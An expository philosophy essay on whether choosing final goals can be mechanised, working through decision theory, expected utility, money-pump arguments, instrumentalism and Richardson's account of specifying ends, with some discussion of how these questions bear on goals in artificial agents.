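# Can choosing among goals be mechanised?

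## What does it mean to say that choosing goals is not algorithmic?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, an organisation or a machine that acts) should choose among options, given what it wants and believes. It starts from the agent's wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality*, some may even regard decision theory as nothing more than a theory of which means to take to certain ends. Where the ends come from, and how an agent could rank them, is a separate problem. Some philosophers, physicists, economists and computer scientists have concluded that no algorithm solves it, though they do not all mean the same thing by that.

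### A student choosing a career

A student finishing a biology degree might have to choose between a place at medical school and an apprenticeship at a boatyard. She knows the pay, the hours and the years of training for both, but she does not know what she wants from a career. Some days she thinks it should be useful to other people, and on other days she wants to make things with her hands. She also suspects that in ten years she will care about something that has not yet occurred to her.

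Anything she aims at is an end, or goal. An instrumental end is one that she pursues because it helps to bring about another, as passing the anatomy exam would be. A final end is one that she pursues for its own sake. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, gives the example of people who want money for a holiday, want the holiday in order to relax, and want to relax in order to feel good. They can say little about why they want to feel good. His other example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its final end is winning, and keeping its queen is an instrumental end. It came to value its queen above its knights only because queens help to win games, and it will sacrifice the queen whenever the sacrifice wins.

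A preference ordering is an agent's ranking of options from better to worse. Theorists usually require it to be complete and transitive, two conditions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out formally. An ordering is complete if, for any options A and B, the agent holds A at least as good as B or B at least as good as A. It is transitive if, whenever the agent holds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, the agent also holds A at least as good as C. The student's ordering is incomplete because she cannot yet compare her two offers.

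A utility function represents such an ordering by assigning numbers to outcomes so that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A is at least as good as B. If the student came to prefer medicine to boats, utilities of 2 and 1 would represent that preference, and so would 90 and 3. (If she can also rank gambles, a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern makes the gaps between the numbers meaningful too.) Earlier economists thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure that explained what people prefer. In modern theory the preferences come first and the numbers only represent them, so she cannot look up her utilities to find out what she prefers.

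An algorithm is a finite set of exact instructions that a computer could carry out. "Choose the option with the highest number" is an algorithm for anyone who has a finite list of options and a number for each. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa once had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. As Petersen tells the story, the philosopher Ernest Nagel suggested that he apply his own theories, and Raiffa protested that this was serious. Raiffa later said in an interview that he and his wife had in fact scored and weighed ten objectives. They then lived for a week as if they had decided, to see how they slept. Petersen makes up scores for three objectives to show what such a calculation looks like:

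| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

With equal weights, Columbia wins by 20 to 19. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61, and with weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins again, by 69 to 61. The arithmetic is easy, but the choice depends on the weights, which can't be derived from the table.

### Four claims under one name

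The philosopher David Schmidtz opens *Rationality within Reason* (1992) with a choice between going off to fight for a cause and staying home with a family that needs him. His friends tell him to list the possible outcomes, give each a probability and a utility, multiply, and take the option with the highest total. His reply is "My friends are wrong". A person could reject the friends' recipe for at least four reasons, and none of them commits him to the other three. Because the recipe is an algorithm, rejecting it for any of these reasons can look like denying that such choices are algorithmic.

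Someone who says that choosing goals is not algorithmic might mean that no program could do what people do when they form or rank their ends. This is the non-computability reading. Petersen holds the opposite view. On the assumption that people are biological machines, he writes, "there must be some algorithm somewhere" that settles these questions. His argument depends on that assumption, and someone who believes that brains exploit physics no computer can reproduce would reject it. Suppose that this person is right about a student choosing a career, and that her uncomputable faculty always leads her to the career that would make her happiest. The other readings can still be false of her, because her objective never varies and the careers have a correct ranking. There are also only finitely many careers, so a table could hold the right answer for every pair, and looking up answers in a table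 is an algorithm. The table would match her answers without doing what she does to reach them, so the non-computability reading has to be a claim about how she reaches them.

On the no-general-procedure reading, no single algorithm answers every question of a given kind about preferences or choices, though a program may well answer particular ones. Suppose the student reasons exactly as a computer would and has one fixed objective, to find a plan that eventually gets her a permanent post. A "plan" here is any set of exact rules for what to do next, of any length and with no time limit. Such plans can imitate any program, with getting the post in place of halting. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it ever halts, so no algorithm can rank all plans by whether they lead to the post. A correct ranking still exists, because each plan either leads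 to the post or does not, and she may easily rank the two plans in front of her.

In a second version of the story, she goes to the boatyard for want of a better idea, grows skilled, and comes to care about wooden hulls more than she has cared about anything before. A simple rule explains the change: people come to value what they do well, a little more each month. A computer could run that rule for her or anyone else. Boatbuilding may also in fact be the better life for her, in which case there was a correct ranking to find. Yet she did not adopt the end because it scored well on an objective she already had. The no-fixed-objective reading claims only that agents do not choose their ends by maximising an objective laid down in advance, which can be true even if the process runs on a computer. A critic may object that an observer could always write down a function that her whole history maximises,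 but even then, a function fitted afterwards would not have guided her choices.

On the no-correct-ranking reading, some choices among ends have no correct answer for an algorithm to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap in a preference ordering. A gap is uniquely resolvable if there is exactly one way to fill it, most naturally because the agent already has the preference but has not reflected enough to notice it. It is multiply resolvable if she could fill it in several ways and nothing determines which. It is irresolvable if the options differ in respects that she cannot weigh against each other. One of the encyclopedia's examples is a comparison between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. If the student's gap is uniquely resolvable, she has a ranking to discover. Otherwise her preferences contain no answer,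 and on this reading nothing else supplies one.

She can still get a decision out of a program in that case. Suppose she always follows a weighted sum like the ones in Raiffa's table, using weights she wrote down at eighteen and never changed. A short program can compute the sum for any pair of careers, and the sum is a fixed objective. The result is definite, but other weights would have given a different result with no less justification. Petersen doubts that hard choices are often like this. He points out that people fret over them because they think one combination of goods would be better for them but don't know which. The fretting is good evidence that people believe this, though they could be mistaken.

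### Generating, ranking and revising

"Choosing goals" also covers three tasks that an agent might perform in quite different ways. The student has to come up with candidate goals and then rank them. Later, she may have to revise goals she already holds, like a doctor who finds at forty that she no longer cares about what drew her to medicine.

Standard models of choice assume that the first two tasks are already done. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon (1953) listed among the usual "givens" of such models the set of alternatives open to choice and the relationships that determine the payoffs. He wrote that these are not themselves objects of rational calculation. Thirty years later, in *Reason in Human Affairs*, Simon (1983) described what people do when they buy a car. They read consumer magazines, talk to friends and visit dealers,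 and in doing so learn about their own tastes as well as about cars. Once they have the facts and their preferences have come to mind, the choice itself may take hardly any time. If Simon is right, a theory that starts with a ready-made list of options and a ready-made utility function leaves out most of the work of choosing.

A program that can rank a list of goals may be unable to add new ones. A student, for example, has to think of working in a boatyard before weighing it against medicine. So a claim about one of these tasks is weak evidence about the other. The physicist David Deutsch's claim is about creating new goals, while Raiffa's calculations rank existing ones.

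Observers can disagree about whether someone has revised a final end. Petersen's example is Ebenezer Scrooge in *A Christmas Carol*. Scrooge may have exchanged the final end of hoarding wealth for that of spreading good cheer, or he may have wanted to be happy all along and changed only his beliefs about what would make him so. His conduct on Christmas morning fits both accounts. On the second, he has revised an instrumental end, which most theories of rational choice readily allow.

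### Aristotle, Hume and Simon

Discussions of this subject often start from Aristotle's statement in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC, that "we deliberate not about ends but about means." He explains that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. They assume the end and work out how to reach it. Aristotle says at the start of the work that each art has its own end, such as health for medicine and a vessel for shipbuilding.

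That describes the student's position after she has chosen. As a doctor she will not ask whether to heal, but she is still deciding whether to become one. Aristotle does allow for deliberation at that level. Later in the same work he describes the person of practical wisdom as someone who deliberates well about what conduces to "the good life in general", and not only to health or strength. The Greek phrase translated as "means" is also broader than the English. It literally means "the things toward the ends", and may cover working out what an end consists in. Lutz (1994), in *Instrumental Rationality and the Human Dimensions*, accordingly dates the restriction of reason to means much later, from Thomas Hobbes and David Hume onward. On his account, Aristotle's followers required reason to select the end too, before rationality was reduced to finding the best means to any end, wise or unwise.

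Hume gave the narrower view its best-known form in *Of liberty and necessity* and the sections that follow it in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He called reason "the slave of the passions". On his account, reason discovers what is true and what leads to what, while passions such as desire and aversion supply the aims. He did not think it contrary to reason for a man to prefer what he admits is his lesser good. Scholars dispute whether he thought reason even requires us to take the means to our ends. His view comes close to the no-correct-ranking reading, at least if reason is the judge of correctness. It does not support the non-computability reading, because Hume thought the passions were entirely law-governed. He argued that human actions follow from motives and character as regularly as the motions of bodies follow from their causes, so that a spectator can commonly infer what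 we will do.

Simon wrote in *Reason in Human Affairs* that reason is "wholly instrumental" and "cannot tell us where to go", and he compared it to a hired gun who will serve any goal, good or bad. Spender (2024), in *Simon and Knight*, traces the idea to a paper Simon wrote as an undergraduate on how Milwaukee's city government divided scarce funds among competing aims. It struck him then that the choice of values determined what the facts meant.

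In the later book, Simon argues that reasoning cannot reach conclusions without premises, and that no accepted rule of inference leads from premises that only describe the world to a conclusion about what someone should do. At least one "should" must therefore be among the starting premises, and any attempt to justify it by logic brings in further "shoulds" that are equally unsupported. Simon also mentions Kurt Gödel's theorem that rich logical systems are always incomplete, but sets it aside as far less important for human affairs than this difficulty.

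The argument applies to anything that reasons, so it doesn't distinguish people from computers. It also covers less of ordinary life than the slogan suggests. It leaves only final ends without support from reason, and Simon added that most of the "shoulds" people utter are subgoals. "Live within your income" sounds like a principle, but reason can explain why a student might sensibly borrow to finish her education.

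### Why people came to ask the question of machines

Simon was also one of the founders of artificial intelligence, and programs that search for means to a stated goal closely fit his picture of reason. The field adopted the assumption that somebody else states the goal. Totschnig (2020) observes in *Fully Autonomous AI* that engineers generally call an artificial agent "autonomous" when it can operate without human guidance, as a robot does when it finds its own way across a warehouse. They take it for granted that the agent has a fixed goal or utility function by which to judge its actions. Philosophers generally use the word for a stronger capacity to decide for oneself what one's goal will be, which is what the student is trying to do.

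The difference had little practical importance until researchers began to worry about machines far more capable than people, whose goals might be dangerous to us. The natural remedy is to give such machines goals like our own, but, as Petersen explains, human values seem too complex and too vague to write down as a program. When designers cannot program a task directly, they usually have the machine learn it, so they would like it to learn its final goals too. But a machine learns by correcting itself against some measure of error, and, as Petersen points out, that measure looks like a further goal behind the one the machine is supposed to be learning.

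A widely held view in the same literature is that a rational machine would not change its final goal, because doing so would be counterproductive by the standard of the goal it has now. Totschnig thinks this view rests on doubtful assumptions about what goals are, and argues that a general AI may well modify its final goal as its understanding of the world develops.

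## What does decision theory say about ends, and where does it stop?

Critics who deny that choosing goals is algorithmic usually have one account of rational choice in view. On that account, an agent chooses among acts, and the outcome of each act depends on the state of the world, which the agent may not know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a person deciding whether to take an umbrella:

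| | It rains | It does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | encumbered, dry | encumbered, dry |
| Leave the umbrella | wet | free, dry |

An umbrella is a means of staying dry, and whether it is worth taking depends on how likely rain is and how much the person minds getting wet. She supplies both judgements herself, and decision theorists show her how to combine them to rank taking the umbrella against leaving it. Someone who enjoys getting soaked could use the same method and leave the umbrella at home without breaking any rule of the theory.

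The combining is a kind of averaging. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, introduces it with a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Weighting each payoff by its chance gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4), so the bet is worth £3 on average. But money is a poor measure of what people want. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, recalls the St Petersburg paradox, in which a ticket pays $2 if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one dollar to the average (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, and so on without end), so the average payoff is infinite. Yet nobody sensible would hand over everything they own for the ticket. Decision theorists therefore replace money with utility, and define the expected utility of an act *a* as

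EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*)

Here P(*s*) is the probability the agent assigns to the world being in state *s*, U(*a*, *s*) is the utility of the outcome of *a* in that state, and the sum runs over all states.

### Where the numbers come from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to get the utilities from an agent's preferences among gambles. Their theorem applies to anyone whose preferences satisfy four conditions, or axioms. Completeness and transitivity are two of them, and must now hold for gambles as well as for sure outcomes. The other two are:

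- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she would give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and would keep B when it is low enough.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that gives A with some probability, and C otherwise, to one that gives B with the same probability, and C otherwise.

Suppose the biology student likes being free and dry best and being wet least, with carrying an umbrella in between. We can give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, since any two numbers will do for the end points. We then ask her what chance of the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative, would be as good as carrying the umbrella for certain. If she answers 80 per cent, carrying the umbrella has a utility of 0.8. On a day with a 30 per cent chance of rain, taking it has an expected utility of 0.8 and leaving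 it has 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so she should take it. The calculation adds little to her earlier answer, which already meant that she would leave the umbrella behind only if her chance of staying dry was better than 80 per cent.

The numbers are more useful when the gamble is more complicated. Suppose the railway station lends umbrellas, and she thinks that if it rains there is an even chance that one will be left. If she leaves hers at home, she has a 70 per cent chance of being free and dry, a 15 per cent chance of carrying a borrowed umbrella and a 15 per cent chance of getting wet. The expected utility is 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.82, which is higher than the 0.8 for taking her own, so now she should leave it at home. We can calculate it this way because she regards carrying an umbrella as exactly as good as an 80 per cent chance of being free and dry and a 20 per cent chance of getting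 wet. Independence lets us swap one for the other inside the larger gamble, which then becomes an 82 per cent chance of being free and dry and an 18 per cent chance of getting wet.

The theorem is that this procedure works for anyone who satisfies the axioms. There is a utility function such that she prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Utilities of 0, 0.8 and 1 could equally be 32, 176 and 212, just as the same temperature has different values in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

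Anyone who satisfies the axioms and acts on her preferences is already maximising utility, and anyone who violates them has no utility function to maximise, so the result doesn't amount to advice to maximise utility. Wedgwood distinguishes two interpretations of this function. For a formalist, it only redescribes how a person ranks gambles. For a realist, she actually prefers some things more strongly than others, and her ranking of gambles is evidence of how strongly. On both interpretations, the utilities come from attitudes she has before anyone calculates anything.

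Wedgwood also points out that every version of the theorem assumes a ranking of infinitely many prospects, and a person with a finite mind can't have infinitely many preferences. Some theorists reply that it is enough if her actual preferences could be extended consistently to a complete set. But there may be many ways to extend them, each giving a different utility function. So even if she is perfectly consistent, there may be no single utility function for a program to work out from her preferences.

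### The weights in Raiffa's decision

Howard Raiffa's choice between Columbia and Harvard shows the same dependence in a case where the options differ in several respects at once. In the scores that Petersen made up, Harvard is two points ahead on research, two points ahead on comfort and five points behind on culture. If the three weights sum to 1 and culture has weight *w*, the other two share the remaining 1 − *w*. Harvard's lead is then

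2(1 − *w*) − 5*w* = 2 − 7*w*

Harvard therefore wins exactly when the weight on culture is below 2/7, or about 29 per cent. So it won with weights of 5, 3 and 2, which give culture 20 per cent, and lost with equal weights and with weights of 3, 3 and 4. It doesn't matter how the Raiffas split the remaining weight between research and comfort, because Harvard leads by the same amount on both.

An analyst could try to find *w* by asking them how much research they would give up for a little more culture, as we asked the student about umbrellas. Their answers would be preferences, though, and if they had no settled view of such trades, the calculation would have no inputs. They could choose round numbers instead, but the result would then depend on those numbers.

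Raiffa described the real decision in *The Early Statistical Years* (Fienberg 2008), a conversation with the statistician Stephen Fienberg. In 1957 Harvard offered to double his Columbia salary, and Columbia belatedly agreed to match the offer and promote him. Raiffa called the choice a close call. Then he and his wife Estelle scored and weighted their ten objectives, agreeing on practically everything, and Harvard came out "the clear winner", although Columbia was better on some counts. He said the exercise helped them see that it wasn't a close call at all.

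Critics of decision theory should admit that this is useful. The Raiffas seem to have had preferences that they could not see as a whole until they wrote them down. But they did not treat the total as final. On a friend's advice, they lived with the decision for a week, which makes sense only if the scores and weights might have been a poor account of what they wanted.

The list of objectives could also miss something. Raiffa said he went to Harvard only because of its new statistics department and knew nothing about business. To his surprise, his working life came to revolve around the business school, where he found a collaborator, Robert Schlaifer, who influenced him perhaps more than anyone else. The list of options could be incomplete too. Even perfect weights could not have ranked a doctorate for Raiffa when he was a master's student, because he had never considered taking one. He told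 Fienberg that it was not "an alternative in my personal decision space".

### Can inconsistent preferences be exploited?

The calculations above assume that the agent satisfies the axioms. The best-known argument that she should is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone with inconsistent preferences worse off by her own standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A. She starts with A and pays a dealer 10 cents to exchange it for C. She then pays 10 cents to exchange C for B, and 10 more to exchange B for A. She now has her original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

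The dealer's scheme works only if the collector is willing to pay something for each exchange, however much she has already spent, and does not look ahead. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* draws a similar pump as a tree of successive choices. A person starts with C and can pay a penny for B, then another for A, then a third to have C back. Suppose she works backwards from the end and sees that if she held A, she would pay to exchange it for C. Buying A would therefore leave her with C and three pence poorer. She prefers having B for a penny, so she stops there. She has not lost out, because she spent the penny on something she prefers to what she had. Philosophers have since designed subtler series of offers to catch people who look ahead, so the argument survives in a more complicated form.

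Even a perfect money-pump argument would barely narrow the choice of ends. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an online exposition of such arguments, makes this point with pizza toppings. Someone who is never indifferent between mushroom, pineapple and onion has eight possible patterns of preference among the three pairs. Six of these are consistent rankings, and any of the six keeps her from paying for a series of trades that returns her to the topping she started with. Consistency therefore rules out only two patterns and gives her no reason to put mushroom first.

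Some writers on artificial intelligence have used money pumps to argue that a highly capable machine will behave as if it maximised expected utility, because an agent that does not maximise it is exploitable and a highly capable machine would not be. Bales rejects this argument. He begins with continuity, for which nobody has produced a money pump. Imagine a machine that ranks A above B and B above C, but will never give up B for a gamble on A that carries any chance of C. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of C, and also to avoid a risk of one in a billion. Each penny buys a reduction in risk that the machine prefers to the penny, so it suffers no guaranteed loss, though its choices may look foolish. A machine might well have such preferences if, for example, its designers made it treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad.

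He also doubts that capable agents will get rid of every exploitable pattern. On a company board with three members, Alice and Bob might prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, so a majority vote produces a cycle like the stamp collector's. Many boards vote this way in ruthlessly competitive markets, and their companies survive. Swindlers rarely exploit such cycles because it is easier to lie to people or to know more than they do. Consistency also takes effort that developers could put into making a machine better informed, and exact maximisation requires more computing than is feasible when an agent distinguishes finely enough between states of the world.

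Bales makes a weaker prediction, that the risk of being exploited will push advanced machines some way towards expected-utility maximisation, especially where someone is likely to take advantage of them. This seems about right. It concerns what machines will probably do, and leaves open whether the axioms are correct standards of reasoning. Even if the stronger prediction were true, we could not infer from it what such a machine would want.

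### Is consistency all that reason can ask?

Instrumentalists don't consider it a defect that decision theory leaves the toppings and the careers unranked. *Instrumentalism* (Fehige 2001) defines the position as the doctrine that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends cannot. Money pumps suit instrumentalists well because they allow criticism without any outside standard. The stamp collector can be criticised because she is losing money that she wants to keep.

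An instrumentalist can defend the position by asking what any further criticism would rest on. Suppose a friend tells the student that she should prefer medicine because doctors relieve suffering. If she cares about relieving suffering, the friend has pointed out a means to something she already wants, or reminded her of an end she had overlooked. If she doesn't care about it even after thinking it over, the friend may call her cold, but it is hard to identify a mistake in her reasoning.

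Critics object that this gives preferences unjustified authority. Wedgwood asks why our preferences should determine what we should do, and why we shouldn't sometimes resist them if we can. Suppose the student wants to be a doctor only because she envies her brother, who is one. Her preferences may be perfectly consistent, and medical school may be the best way to satisfy them, but neither fact shows that she has a good reason to go. An instrumentalist will reply that if she dislikes her envy, that is another preference and belongs in the calculation. This reply works for most people, but not for someone who is content to be envious.

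Wedgwood raises a different objection in the same paper by asking what a preference is. In ordinary English, to prefer one thing to another is either to like it more or to choose it. These can differ, since someone who likes cream in her coffee may drink it black on her doctor's orders. Some decision theorists instead use "preference" to mean a judgement that one option is better. Wedgwood argues that a rational person's likings and choices need not obey the axioms, and that only judgements about what is better can serve as the preferences the theory requires. In that case, he concludes, rational choice aims at what is good rather than at satisfying preferences. His argument is a problem for Humeans who want utilities to measure only likes and dislikes. A Humean could still answer that calling one career better only expresses an attitude towards it, and the dispute would then be about what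 value judgements are.

Fehige's own version of instrumentalism is harder to dismiss, because he does not count everything a person pursues as one of her ends. On his Hearty View, to act rationally is in essence to look after the things that are dear to us. A state of affairs is dear to someone if she would be pleased by fully and vividly imagining it, subject to various refinements (she must be sober, for instance, and not pleased only because it would lead to something else). Suppose the student pursues medicine for years, but vividly imagining a doctor's life leaves her cold, while the thought of a finished hull delights her. Fehige could criticise her pursuit of medicine as a failure to look after what she cares about, without ranking anyone's ends from outside. If both pictures delighted her equally, his view would give her no further guidance.

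### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

An instrumentalist who relies on consistency alone has a further problem, because people can describe even the stamp collector as consistent. Bales gives the case of a trader who pays a penny to exchange an apple for a banana, another to exchange the banana for a carrot, and a third to exchange the carrot for an apple. Her preferences seem cyclic, but she may want a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. An apple now and an apple later would then be different outcomes, and there would be no cycle. AI Impacts, a research group, gives a more familiar example in an essay on such arguments. An airline could claim to have money-pumped a passenger who flies out and back, since she has paid to end up where she started, but she wanted the trip.

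The same move works for any behaviour whatever, and the proof is short. Take an agent with a deterministic policy, which is a rule that fixes its next action given everything it has observed and done so far. Call a complete record of its observations and actions a history. Now define a utility function over histories:

U(*h*) = 1 if every action in *h* is the one the policy prescribes at that point, and U(*h*) = 0 otherwise.

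An agent that follows the policy produces a history with utility 1 however the world turns out, so its expected utility is 1 whatever probabilities it assigns. No history has a utility above 1, so no policy can do better, and any policy with some chance of departing from this one does worse. The agent therefore maximises expected utility. The proof requires only that the policy be deterministic, so it applies to a chess champion and also to a creature that only twitches.

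(If an agent sometimes tosses a coin to decide, we can give utility 1 to every history that its coin might produce. It still maximises the function, but so would an agent that always chose heads, and the function does not account for the coin.)

A defender of expected-utility theory can use this result to answer any counterexample drawn from behaviour. Suppose a critic describes a student who enrols in medicine, leaves for the boatyard, pays to re-enrol and leaves again, and claims that no utility function fits her. The defender can construct one by giving utility 1 to exactly that life. But this defence achieves very little, because the same method would have produced an equally good fit if she had stayed in medicine. Nobody could have used the function to predict her departure, because constructing it requires already knowing what she would do. Nor does it explain why she left, since it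 favours leaving only because she did.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah makes a related argument, summarised in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so maximising a utility function does not show that a system has a goal. The comment accepts this reasoning as technically sound but finds it incomplete. The result holds only if utility can depend on whole histories, including the agent's own actions, whereas people who worry about goal-directed machines usually have in mind machines with preferences about how the world ends up.

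With that restriction, consistency does rule something out. *A simple toy coherence theorem* considers a small case in which only final states have value. If an agent's choices reveal preferences among those states that never form a cycle, we can rank the states, number them in order, and obtain a value function for which the agent's policy is optimal. Cyclic choices fit such a function only if all the options in the cycle are equally good. The fruit trader ends with an apple and three pence less, when she could have kept both the apple and the money. If she values money at all, no ranking of final states makes her trades optimal.

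But this restriction is itself an assumption about ends. Saying that only final states matter, or that having an apple is the same outcome at any time, limits what the agent can care about. The axioms do not settle what those limits should be, so Bales concludes that a useful prediction about an advanced machine would need substantive knowledge of the kind of utility function it is likely to have. The restriction is hardest for instrumentalists to defend, because they deny that ends can be judged unreasonable by reason alone. They therefore cannot argue that no reasonable person cares whether she holds an apple at one moment or another.

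Instrumentalists have another way to answer. Fehige proposes that a person's end is whatever pleases her when she vividly imagines it. If so, her ends are psychological facts, and evidence other than her trades bears on them. We can ask the trader whether the thought of a carrot at the second moment delights her. If it doesn't, she has wasted threepence, but if it does, she has spent the money on what she wanted, and an instrumentalist has no further question to ask her.

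## How can a final end be judged without a further end to judge it by?

An instrumentalist doesn't question a person's final ends. He may suspect that judging them is impossible, since nobody can judge a final end without something to judge it by. Petersen turns this suspicion into an argument about learning, with roots in Aristotle and Hume. If the argument is sound, neither a biology student nor a machine could ever learn a new final end.

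### The regress argument

Written out in full, the argument has six steps:

1. An agent learns only when it adjusts itself in response to some measure of error.
2. A measure of error compares how things are with how they should be, so it implies a standard.
3. An agent that learned a new final end would therefore adjust its old end by some standard.
4. An agent that adjusts an end by a standard holds that end only as a means of meeting the standard.
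5. No agent holds a final end only as a means.
6. So the end that the agent adjusted was never final, and the standard was its real final end.

Petersen first excludes accidents from what counts as learning. If cosmic rays or a dull hammer rearranged his brain and he thought better afterwards, he would not say that he had learned anything. He also explains why experience can correct instrumental ends. The instruction "Gather the purple berries" is also a guess about how to get nourishment, and experience can correct the instruction if the guess turns out to be wrong. A final end contains no guess about how to get anything else, so there seems to be nothing in it for experience to correct.

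Programs that learn from rewards fit the argument well. Such a program receives a number that depends on what it observes, and gradually learns which actions bring higher numbers. Petersen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that the program learns only better estimates of instrumental values. Its final value is the function that assigns the rewards, which does not change.

Suppose the student takes up medicine for its own sake and leaves after two years because it makes her miserable. According to the argument, she must have wanted happiness all along and mistaken medicine for a way to get it. By the same reasoning, she could give up happiness as an end only by judging it against a further standard. Every standard she can learn to revise therefore needs another behind it, which philosophers call a regress.

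The fourth step needs examining. An editor may cut a chapter from a novel because it is inconsistent with an earlier one, but the novelist did not write the chapter only as a means to consistency. Similarly, the student might judge medicine by her misery without ever having pursued it only in order to be happy. A defender of the argument can reply that the novelist wanted a good book and that consistency is part of a good book. But this reply appeals to a larger end, and we can ask again what would justify that one.

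### Stopping, going on for ever, or going round

Anyone who keeps asking for reasons must either stop at something with no further reason behind it, go on for ever, or let some of her reasons support one another.

Hume stopped asking for reasons at final ends, and so do instrumentalists. In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) quotes Bernard Williams, who thought that at least one reason must have nothing behind it and "holds itself up". He also discusses Harry Frankfurt, who argued that a person cannot even ask how to live unless he already cares about some things. Schmidtz accepts a version of Frankfurt's point, but adds that the things a person starts from need not stay fixed, just as people outgrow childhood even though it is the foundation of adulthood. So the student can examine some of her ends this year while taking the others for granted, and examine those others later.

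Judging each standard by a further one for ever is not a serious option for a finite mind. The student would need infinitely many standards and would never finish checking them. Even if she could, each standard would depend on the next for its authority.

Mutual support is more promising, because people already seem to rely on it when they form beliefs. Petersen imagines someone who sees a tiny flying elephant. She should distrust her eyes if she has just taken a hallucinogen, but if she is visiting a secret genetics laboratory, she might decide that such animals exist after all. Any of her beliefs can be revised, and she gives up the one whose loss least disrupts the rest. If ends can support and correct one another in the same way, she could revise any of them without appealing to a further end.

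### Is all deliberation about ends?

Aristotle's remark that we deliberate only about means would leave the student with nothing to deliberate about until she had some ends. Aurel Kolnai took the opposite view in *Deliberation is of Ends* (1962). Sylvan's *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* describes him as holding that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends, and that working out the means to an end is theoretical reasoning, the kind people use to find out facts.

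Suppose the student wants the cheapest medical school that will admit her. A clerk with a pile of prospectuses could find it without caring whether she becomes a doctor. But if that school is a day's journey from her sick mother, she can't choose from the prospectuses alone. She has to decide how much it matters to be near her mother and to stay out of debt, which are both ends.

This describes well what people find difficult about such choices. It is less convincing as an account of every choice, because someone who knows which school is cheapest may still fail to apply, and moving from knowing to applying seems to be a practical matter. It also does not answer the regress argument. A Humean can agree that the student is deliberating about her ends but say she is only finding out which desire is stronger. Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, anticipates this reply to his own defence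 of deliberation about ends, which a critic may call "a purely verbal victory" unless it also shows that deliberation can modify ends rationally.

### Making a vague end definite

Henry Richardson's answer is specification, which means making a vague end more definite. In an example Sylvan adapts from him, a diner wants something light and vegetarian, sees that only the salad qualifies, thinks it would be quite nice, and decides to have it. He wants the salad for its own sake, not as a means to eating something light and vegetarian, although he reached that desire by reasoning from a vaguer one. Similarly, someone who intends to respect a friend's privacy may decide to knock before entering her room. Knocking is what respecting her privacy consists of in that situation, rather than a step that brings about respect for it later.

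A definite end need not follow logically from a vague one either. The student wants a good career, but this doesn't entail medicine or boats, so she needs a way of specifying it that isn't arbitrary. In his doctoral dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), Richardson proposes that a person should specify an end so as to get the best fit among all her ends. Suppose the student wants to be useful, to make things with her hands and to live near her mother. Specifying a good career as the one that helps the most people leaves out making things by hand, while specifying it as building wooden yachts leaves out usefulness, at least as she sees it. "Making things by hand that people badly need" fits both ends, and it might lead her to think of making artificial limbs, which nobody had offered her. A limb workshop near her mother's house would fit even better.

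She checks each specification against several ends at once, never against a single further end. She can also make those ends more definite. For example, she may realise that by "useful" she had always meant useful to people she can meet.

Richardson (1994) also rejects the assumption that the most general ends must support all the others. *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends by Henry Richardson*, Garver's review of the book, quotes Richardson's criticism of the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wanted practical reasoning to start from a few very general axioms. Richardson replies that a judgement can be particular and still be among the firmest a person has. The student may be more certain that she spent an afternoon well shaping one plank than she is of any theory of good careers. If a theory implied that she had wasted the afternoon, she could reasonably doubt the theory.

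Critics can object that specifying an end only interprets it and never changes it, and Schmidtz makes a version of this objection. A man may consider whether to wear a maroon tie without considering whether to wear a suit, or whether to run two miles without considering whether to exercise. By the same reasoning, the student has worked out what would count as a good career but has not asked whether to want one.

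Whether the student has changed her end depends on how much the vague end already contained. Petersen repeats Bostrom's example of a machine whose goal is to realise whatever values Bostrom has described in an envelope. The machine can only revise its beliefs about this goal, because Bostrom has already written the answer. The student's end may have no answer fixed in advance. If she could have turned "a good career" into either medicine or making limbs without misreading what she wanted, then her deliberation added something to her end. Afterwards she will refuse offers that her old end would have let her accept. Petersen is willing to call both cases learning, and he concludes that an agent can learn a final end if the end is abstract enough to be made more specific.

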